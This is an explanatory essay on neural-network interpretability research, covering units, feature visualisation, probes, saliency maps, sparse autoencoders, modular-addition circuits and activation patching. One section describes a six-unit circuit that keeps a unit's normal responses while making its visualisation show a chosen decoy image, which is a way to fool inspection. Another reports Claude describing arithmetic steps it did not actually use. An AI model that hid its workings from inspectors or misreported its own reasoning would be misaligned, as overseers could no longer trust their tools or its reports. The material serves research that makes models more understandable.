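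The method behind the V-shape reading can also mislead. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* explains how with an invented unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which look unrelated until somebody realises that Italy manufactures or grows them all. A patient person can find something in common among almost any six things. A shared property is worth believing when it correctly predicts that the unit will respond to a seventh thing, one that nobody used to come up with the property.

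### From 1.7% to 90%

Newspaper coverage of Cammarata's essay focused mostly on two percentages. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that about 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. A new preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, instead counts "poles", the positive and negative ends of each unit's range. He and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

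thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like, and nearly everything about the two measurements does differ. In the 2023 project, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had one language model write a short explanation of each unit from text that excited it. A second model then used only the explanation to guess the unit's activation on every word of other passages. A unit counted towards the 1.7% if the guesses correlated with the real activations at more than 0.7, which means that the explanation accounted for about half the variation. A unit could fail because it was a jumble, or because the explanation was clumsy, or because the model was bad at guessing numbers.

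The new audit instead checks whether the things that excite a pole belong together, which leaves more to judgement. Cammarata gives the example of a unit for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers related. Counting poles rather than whole units also makes a finding of one job more likely. A unit that goes strongly positive for recipes and strongly negative for tax law has two poles with one job each, but would have two jobs if counted as a whole.

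Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 units have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain much of the change. Better model design can't explain it either, because the model is the same. But the criterion and the tools both changed, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Cammarata says that any such score is a rough guide and that the exact number depends on thresholds.

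Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the field's overall picture. IBTimes UK reports his complaint that the essay's definition of a single-meaning unit is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also still thinks superposition is real, according to Takvim's *Yapay zekanın içini okumak mümkün olabilir! Yapay zekanın kara kutusu açılıyor mu?*. His other objection would apply even if every unit had a clear label. Hindustan Times reports his worry that people may understand some of what a unit does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. A unit for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a unit for socks, and a picture of either unit would not show this.

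Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because one can label most of the parts in a machine and still understand very little of what they do together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of units matter is an open question.

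Both sides may also be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, but not in the units that Cammarata studies. She argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much of the interference that makes the five-feature scheme fail. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give some support to Cammarata's view of the units. They found that the units themselves describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so untangling them may add little.

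Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word through only a few of its many blocks of units. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those units' activations to zero at every step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which matters for anyone who relies on top-activating examples. But the range that matters is much wider than the top nine. Most of a unit's influence came from the highest and lowest 3% of its activations, which in a collection the size of ImageNet would be about 38,000 pictures at each end.

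They found that most units had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, but they say some units are polysemantic. One responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

All the sparsity figures came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of units that models had to keep fell with size in all four families of conventional models. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But the absolute number of units rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. Larger models may have units that are easier to name but still leave a researcher with far more of them to account for at every step.

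### A circuit that fakes the picture

The dispute over 4e:55 concerns how people interpret pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a synthesised picture has to be related to the unit's ordinary behaviour at all. They built a circuit that preserves a unit's responses to photographs but makes its feature visualisation show any image they choose, such as the Mona Lisa.

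The circuit has six units. One is the original unit, which might detect cats. A second is a decoy, whose own feature visualisation is the picture that the designers want people to see. The third is a small classifier whose output $c$ is 0 for natural photographs and 1 for the kind of image that the visualisation loop produces. Two more units act as gates, and the sixth adds up what they let through. With $f$ for the original unit's activation, $d$ for the decoy's, and $k$ for some very large number, the output is

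$$a = \max(0,\ f - kc) + \max\big(0,\ d - k(1-c)\big)$$

Suppose $k$ is 1,000. On a photograph of a cat, $f$ might be 8 and $d$ might be 3. Since $c$ is 0, the first gate passes on 8 and the second gives max(0, 3 − 1,000) = 0, so the output is 8, as before. Feature visualisation starts its loop from noise, which doesn't look like a photograph, so $c$ is 1. The first gate is then shut and the second passes on the decoy's activation. Every adjustment that raises the output excites the decoy, so the loop ends up drawing the decoy's picture.

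The manipulation barely reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet, which went from 69.146% to 68.744%, a difference of 201 photographs in the standard test set of 50,000. Someone who tested the network on ordinary photographs would hardly notice the change, and someone who inspected it by feature visualisation would see images that the designers had chosen. Top-activating photographs would not have been misleading, because the unit still responds to photographs as it did before. An inspector could also find the circuit by tracing the connections, if she thought to look for it.

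Nobody is likely to build such a circuit by accident, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks process synthesised images differently from photographs. They compared activations layer by layer in an unmanipulated InceptionV1. If the synthesised image for a category shows what the network detects in real members of that category, the two should produce similar activations. Through most of the network, however, activations for the synthesised image were typically no more similar to those for photographs of its own category than activations for photographs of an unrelated category were. The similarity appeared only towards the end. An image can therefore strongly excite a unit by a different route from photographs, even in an unmanipulated network.

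Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what an observer can work out from the pictures alone. Suppose she knows which input excites a unit most and which excites it least, and wants to predict its activation on a new input. For an arbitrary network, the pictures don't guarantee that she will predict better than she could without them, because the activation could be anything between the two extremes.

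Someone who sees only the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs may not be able to tell how even a very simple function weighs its features. In the horse-and-camel classifier, the shape and background weights add up to 1. As long as both are positive, a horse on grass scores highest and a camel on sand scores lowest. Those inputs and the maximum score are the same whether the shape weight is 0.99 or 0.01, but a horse on sand scores 0.98 in the first case and −0.98 in the second. Assuming that the function is linear doesn't help tell the two cases apart, and even that is far more than anyone can assume about a real network.

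A strong enough assumption does help. If the observer knows that a unit's activation can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of distance between two images, then

$$|a_u(x) - a_u(x^*)| \le L\,\lVert x - x^*\rVert$$

If a unit has a maximum activation of 10 and a limit $L$ of 2, an image at distance 1 from the synthesised picture must produce an activation of at least 8. At distance 5, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0, which is useless. Photographs usually lie far from synthesised images, so the limit would have to be very small to give a useful guarantee about them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest designing networks with such constraints built in.

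### Whether people can predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) measured how useful these pictures are in practice. They showed people reference pictures for a unit in InceptionV1, either synthesised images or the photographs that excited the unit most and least. The participants then saw two new photographs and had to say which one excited the unit strongly.

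People who saw synthesised images were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images do carry information about how units respond to photographs. But people who saw photographs, which were included only as a baseline, were right 92% of the time, and were also faster and more confident. Photographs still did better when participants saw only one reference picture (73% to 65%), and the result held for both experts and lay people.

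The task favoured photographs in one respect, since the test pictures were photographs too. It was also easy, because one of the two test pictures activated the unit strongly and the other came from the opposite end of its range. A person could score well with only a roughly correct description. For unit 4e:55, someone guided by either "cats and cars" or "V shapes" would pick the correct photograph nearly every time.

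Defenders of feature visualisation could reply that its purpose is to show what causes a unit to fire, which photographs leave unclear. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that excited a unit and asked participants which of two square patches would change the activation more if covered. If a unit responds to a dog's head, covering the head should change the activation more than covering the lawn. Participants with no reference pictures got 60% right, presumably by guessing that the main object mattered. Synthesised images raised this to 68%, and various other displays, including photographs, raised it to 66–67%. All the pictures helped a little, but the synthesised ones had no clear advantage in showing what causes a unit to fire.

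A follow-up bears on Cammarata's claim that better architectures have made image networks more legible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave people the prediction task for units from nine networks, some of them far larger and more recent than InceptionV1. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the latest ones appeared to be harder. Cammarata studied different networks, and he examined units at length, while the participants had a few pictures and a few seconds. Still, his figure of 99–100% is based on whether units made sense to him, while the experiment measured whether pictures allowed other people to predict anything. Running the prediction task on his retrained network would show whether the units that made sense to him are also ones other people can make predictions about.

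At Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues did something similar for language models, using passages of text instead of pictures. They had AI agents write a description of each unit and gave it to another model, which could tell passages that excited the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This is again the easy version of the task, since a description that mentions Colorado but leaves out tornadoes would almost always pass against random text. In a stricter test, they removed a unit and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that excited units more than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. This is a form of feature visualisation that works from a description, and its success suggests the descriptions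 are good, though such extreme text may be a poor guide to how a unit behaves on ordinary text.

A single picture shows only that one input produces one activation. That is enough to refute a claim that a unit responds only to cats, which is how a picture of a pool table could contradict a description that had stood for six years. The claim "This unit detects V shapes" covers an unlimited number of untried pictures, and its support comes from how many new cases it has predicted correctly, especially cases where a rival description would have been wrong.

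Even a perfect description of what excites a unit doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with the activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the unit pushes the model towards the word "John", because the software is called John the Ripper. The unit looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone, and an automatic description of the text that excites it doesn't mention the name. Across the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They could measure this only by looking at what each unit adds to the model's output and by switching units off.

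## Reading and altering a network's internal activity

Researchers can look beyond single units by recording a whole layer's activations and searching for patterns that correlate with some property of the input. To learn whether the network relies on such a pattern, they have to change it and see what happens to the output.

### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through a network whose weights stay fixed and saves the activations from one layer. She then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations alone, and tests it on new examples. The simplest probe takes a list of activations $h$ and computes

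$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained such a probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly. ELMo's activations may encode each word's part of speech, or they may only identify the word, with the probe having learned from nearly 40,000 training sentences that "dog", for example, is usually a noun.

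Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to tell these apart. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, so that "dog" might be 17 in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

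| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on grammar and more than 20 on memorising, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a large probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). The control also complicated the comparison of ELMo's layers. A linear probe scored higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may score higher only because it makes words easier to identify.

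*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random label never changes, so a probe can only memorise the labels of words it has seen and guess the rest. This makes selectivity hard to interpret as a measure of how much grammar a layer contains. Low selectivity is still a warning that a probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself.

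A selective probe shows that information is present in the activations, but even control tasks can't show that the network uses it. If a unit in the horse classifier tracked which way the horse faces but all its outgoing weights were zero, a probe could read the direction perfectly even though the rest of the network never used it. The probe wouldn't reveal this, but changing the unit's activation would, because the classifier's answer would stay the same.

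### Heat maps of untrained networks

A heat map marks the parts of one input that a method scores as important for the network's output. The basic version uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the score for "horse" would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. In the two-weight classifier, the gradient is the two weights. In deep networks these maps tend to look noisy, so researchers have devised variants. One of them, guided backpropagation, works backwards from the output as the gradient calculation does, but sets negative values to zero at each unit, which yields crisp pictures of the animal.

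*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers block by block, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at every stage. The gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when no learned weights were left. The researchers pointed out that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines whatever is in a photograph, produces very similar pictures without any network.

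A third group of methods multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized. The signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once, but a person looking at the picture would probably not have noticed.

The researchers also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise the digit.

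Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images partly explained the earlier sanity-check results. If an image contains a single digit on a black background, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network that responds to bright strokes will produce the same map. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from the obvious one. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one.

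Guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, at least when the image contains something for the network to ignore. But Yona and Greenfeld mostly judged their maps by eye, on examples, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. They also concluded, more generally, that passing the random-network check is not enough to show which method is better. The original result still holds for a photograph of one centred bird, where a map that outlines the bird would look much the same if the network had learned nothing about birds.

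### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its labels describe. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed to untangle superposed features, need no labels. The autoencoder takes a list of activations $h$ and computes a much longer list of coefficients $f$, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from those coefficients:

$$f = \rho(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

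Each column of $W_d$ is one entry in the dictionary, a pattern of activation across the layer, and its coefficient says how much of that pattern is present. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 4. A dictionary with one entry per unit needs coefficients of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. A dictionary that contains the entry (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the same activations with one coefficient of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. If that combination is common in the data, training will tend to give it its own entry, and the researcher can then look for what the inputs that use the entry have in common.

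The penalty also distorts the coefficients. With $\lambda = 1$, the best coefficient in this example is 4.5, because shrinking it from 5 lowers the penalty by 0.5 and raises the error by only 0.25. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

By 2024 several companies had trained autoencoders on large language models and published striking lists of entries. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from putting the method to practical use. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly. A probe limited to about 20 dictionary entries worked on familiar kinds of message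 but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Even a linear probe on the full rebuilt activations did worse than the probe on the raw ones, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some relevant information. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The test suited the probe because the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to label, but researchers who use them this way have to know that the patterns come from what the model learned.

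Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network check to autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the activations of each model and of copies with random weights. They then scored the autoencoders with a common method, in which a language model described each sampled entry based on the text that activated it, and a test measured whether the description helped predict which words in new passages would activate the entry.

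For the larger models, descriptions of entries from random copies scored about as well as those from trained models. The gap was wider for smaller models. Scores were near chance only in a control where the researchers fed the model fresh random noise in place of every word.

This is probably because an autoencoder can find an entry for "the word Tuesday" in any network that keeps Tuesday distinct from other words, including a random one. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each entry. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. In random copies, entries at every depth responded to only one or a few words. Autoencoders therefore do pick up something that trained models have learned, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

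### Testing against explicit alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found "active" regions in its brain, because they had tested so many small regions that some appeared active by chance. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, and proposes testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, the simplest being that the network computes nothing relevant.

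In practice, a researcher runs the whole analysis on the real network and gets a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. She repeats it on $B$ copies with random weights and counts how many, $m$, score at least as high. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, all of them worse than the real network, this gives 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

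The paper tried this on BERT with 100 random copies. A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer of the trained model, far better than by guessing, but it did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, probes on the trained model did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word when it enters the network. The test shows only that those layers add too little to distinguish from random processing.

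A third test used probes on Pythia-160m, one of the smaller Pythia models, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. Some researchers had taken success at this as a sign that language models build a map of the world. The random copies in this test kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers but stayed higher in the trained layers, so the trained model did build something beyond its embeddings.

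As the place-name test shows, the question researchers answer depends on the alternative they choose. They can randomise everything to test whether training matters at all, or keep the word numbers to test what the later layers contribute. They could also use a half-trained copy to investigate when the pattern appeared. None of these comparisons rules out a second explanation that fits the trained network equally well.

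### Adding modulo 113

In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. She can delete an activation by setting it to zero or to its average, or patch it by replacing it with its value on another input. Suppose the network is processing a photograph of a horse. If replacing one unit's activation with its value on a photograph of a camel changes the answer to "camel", that unit has a causal effect on the answer.

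*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used interventions to confirm one of the most complete explanations of a trained network so far. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. It is a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One attention step combines information from the two numbers, and a layer of 512 units processes the result. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

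They noticed that weights and activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. From this they worked out that the network treats numbers as angles:

1. It converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of two angles, $\alpha = 2\pi k a/113$ and $\beta = 2\pi k b/113$. It does this for five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

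$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, which has the angle $\gamma = 2\pi k c/113$, it computes

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies, and the $c$ with the highest total is the answer.

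For 50 + 80 with $k$ = 14, each step from one number to the next turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle, or 44.6°. With full turns removed, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. The cosine of the sum is 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, and the sine is 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) = 0.619. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle for 17, so 17 scores exactly 1.

Using only one frequency would make the network's answers unreliable. On this circle, the number 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 and scores 0.998, so even slight noise could change the answer. The other frequencies order the numbers differently. For $k$ = 35, the number 25 lies almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

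The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores, one for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$. A good fit is only a correlation, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to test whether it depended on the parts they had described. They measured the effect using the loss, the error that training reduces. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

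| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with formulas based on a single frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of units that carry the sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. The network worked slightly better without the parts that the explanation leaves out, presumably because they contributed only noise. These results support the explanation much more strongly than the usual finding that deleting an important-looking part makes a network worse, since deleting almost any part makes most networks worse.

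The explanation also revealed progress that test scores had hidden. The network memorised its training sums early but failed on new ones for thousands of rounds, then improved abruptly, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much saved copies of the network from different points in training relied on the five frequencies. The wave-based method had begun to form after about 1,400 rounds and was largely in place by 9,400, while the error on new sums had hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

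Palumbo and colleagues checked the account against their own requirements for a valid interpretation and found that it met them. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed only that the 512 units produce the right sines and cosines, not how units that just add up their inputs and cut off negative values can do this. The later paper set out to explain it with a formal proof.

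### The clock, the pizza and the remainder

Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on this task can get every sum right using different methods, so one careful study is not enough. Some of their networks appeared to use the Clock algorithm, Nanda's method, and others the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle.

The difference in method comes from a difference in equipment. The Clock has to multiply one activation by another, and attention makes that possible, because it scales one set of activations by weights that depend on others. The researchers added a dial that ran from 1, for ordinary attention, down to 0, for attention that ignores the input. At the low end, networks mostly came out as Pizzas. A Pizza needs nothing more than absolute values, which two ordinary units can supply, since $|x| = \rho(x) + \rho(-x)$. The midpoint of the two numbers lies at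 half the angle of their sum, so the network has to double it, and a convenient approximation does that:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

Two measurements distinguished Pizza networks from Clock networks. A Pizza network uses the plain sum of the two numbers in its calculation, so a small change to either number should have the same effect on the output. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the typical Pizza and 33% in the typical Clock. The second measurement used numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which Pizza networks handle poorly. When the researchers left a Pizza network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular distances between the numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

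Most networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, downloaded two of the original networks, one of each kind. They took all the units that shared a frequency and plotted their inputs just after the attention step. Both networks produced the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. In both, the units responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be the mark of a Pizza. They also proved that a disc must appear if each unit treats the two numbers alike, and found that trained networks nearly always meet this condition.

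Zhong and colleagues mainly measured how the output scores behave, while the later team measured an early stage of the calculation. Two networks could match at that stage and still differ later, so the disc alone doesn't explain away the differences in the outputs.

Some of the same researchers had already proposed a description that covers both kinds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 or 113 cannot be split into smaller factors, so the networks use an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close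 together on its circle, as 17 and 25 do for $k$ = 14, and the correct answer is the only number in every group. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and results from networks of several designs agreed.

They liken the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether those are one algorithm or two depends on what a person wants to know. The difference matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, since a Pizza fails on opposite numbers and a Clock doesn't, but it doesn't matter for predicting how many frequencies a network will use.

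How legible a mechanism looks also depends on the mathematics the researcher uses to analyze it. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime as well, and earlier analyses found a jumble of every possible frequency in their activity. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from analyzing the activity with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so one can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get $3^6$, which is 1. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the network's activity showed only a few clear frequencies. The network was adding the exponents on a circle, a mechanism that someone relying on the earlier analyses would have called uninterpretable.

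### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model does far more than add, and nobody has explained one as fully as Nanda's network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, handles single short prompts. They trained a second network to imitate the model's blocks of units using a large dictionary of features, much like a sparse autoencoder's. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and diagrammed the strongest contributions.

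*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes two parallel paths for computing "36 + 59". One estimates the rough size of the total. The other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the total lies between 88 and 97, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95. This resembles what the small networks do, since each path leaves several possibilities and only one fits both.

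When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the traced paths included no carrying step. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. A model's account of its reasoning is itself an output, and in this case it didn't accurately describe the mechanism.

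The trace diagram describes an imitation of the model, so researchers have to confirm it by suppressing or boosting features in the original and checking that the answer changes as predicted. The diagram would also omit any path that the imitation missed, including one that carries the 1. Anthropic acknowledged that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to interpret the trace of a prompt a few dozen words long. The tools are still changing quickly. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved way to read out the concepts at a model's middle layers, and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

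### When an intervention misleads

Deleting or patching a whole unit is an imprecise test because features are often spread over many units. Researchers therefore also patch along a direction, meaning a particular combination of units, and leave the rest of the layer's activity unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can appear to find a mechanism where there is none.

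A network with three units illustrates this. Suppose it has to return whatever number $x$ it receives. Its units have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their weighted sum, with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit carries the number but has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The second could affect the output, but its activation is always zero, so the third unit alone produces the result.

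We now run the network on 1 and patch in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The average of those two activations is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as it would if that direction carried the number to the output. But the patch has actually moved information from a unit that has no effect on the output into a normally inactive unit that does.

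Two further checks would expose the error. The activations (3, 2, 1) never occur on a real input, because the second unit is always zero. Patching only the second unit, which is the only one of the pair that reaches the output, changes nothing because it is zero in both runs. Makelov and colleagues found directions with this structure in GPT-2, including in a well-studied task where the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something.

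In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and correct explanations can meet it too. When a network spreads a feature over many units, some of them usually have little effect on the output, and a direction that captures the feature properly will include those units. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, though they said the examples had moved the field forward.

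The reply weakens the test for illusions more than it weakens the warning. However we define an illusion, the patch in the three-unit network produces the right output by a route that the network never takes without the patch. A researcher who reports a successful patch on a large model, where nobody can list the activations that occur naturally, needs evidence that the model also uses the same direction when it isn't patched.

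## Watching models on real inputs

Most people whose news, loans or medical scans pass through a model can see only what goes in and what comes out. Researchers who study models with the same limited view have taken many of their ideas from the study of animals.

### Machines in their surroundings

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, relate what an animal does to both its body and its environment. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) called for a similar science of algorithms. They argue that an algorithm's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its code, so even someone who has the code may be unable to predict it. Stock-trading programs, for example, react to one another faster than any person can, and the result is sometimes a sudden market crash that an engineer would not have foreseen by reading one program's code.

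They also think that engineers ask too little about the systems they build. A benchmark can show that a driverless car copes with rain, but not how aggressively it overtakes or how it divides risk between its passengers and people on foot. For a fuller list of questions, Rahwan and colleagues turned to Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, who distinguished four things one can ask about any behaviour. For a car's habit of overtaking, they would be:

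1. Mechanism. What triggers the overtaking, and how do the car's software, sensors and steering carry it out?
2. Development. Did the car acquire the habit from its engineers' design choices, from its training data or from a later update?
3. Function. What does the habit do for the people who buy or sell the car, so that cars with it stay on the road?
4. Evolution. Which earlier systems did it come from, and how did it spread? Manufacturers may share software, and a single update can change millions of cars at once.

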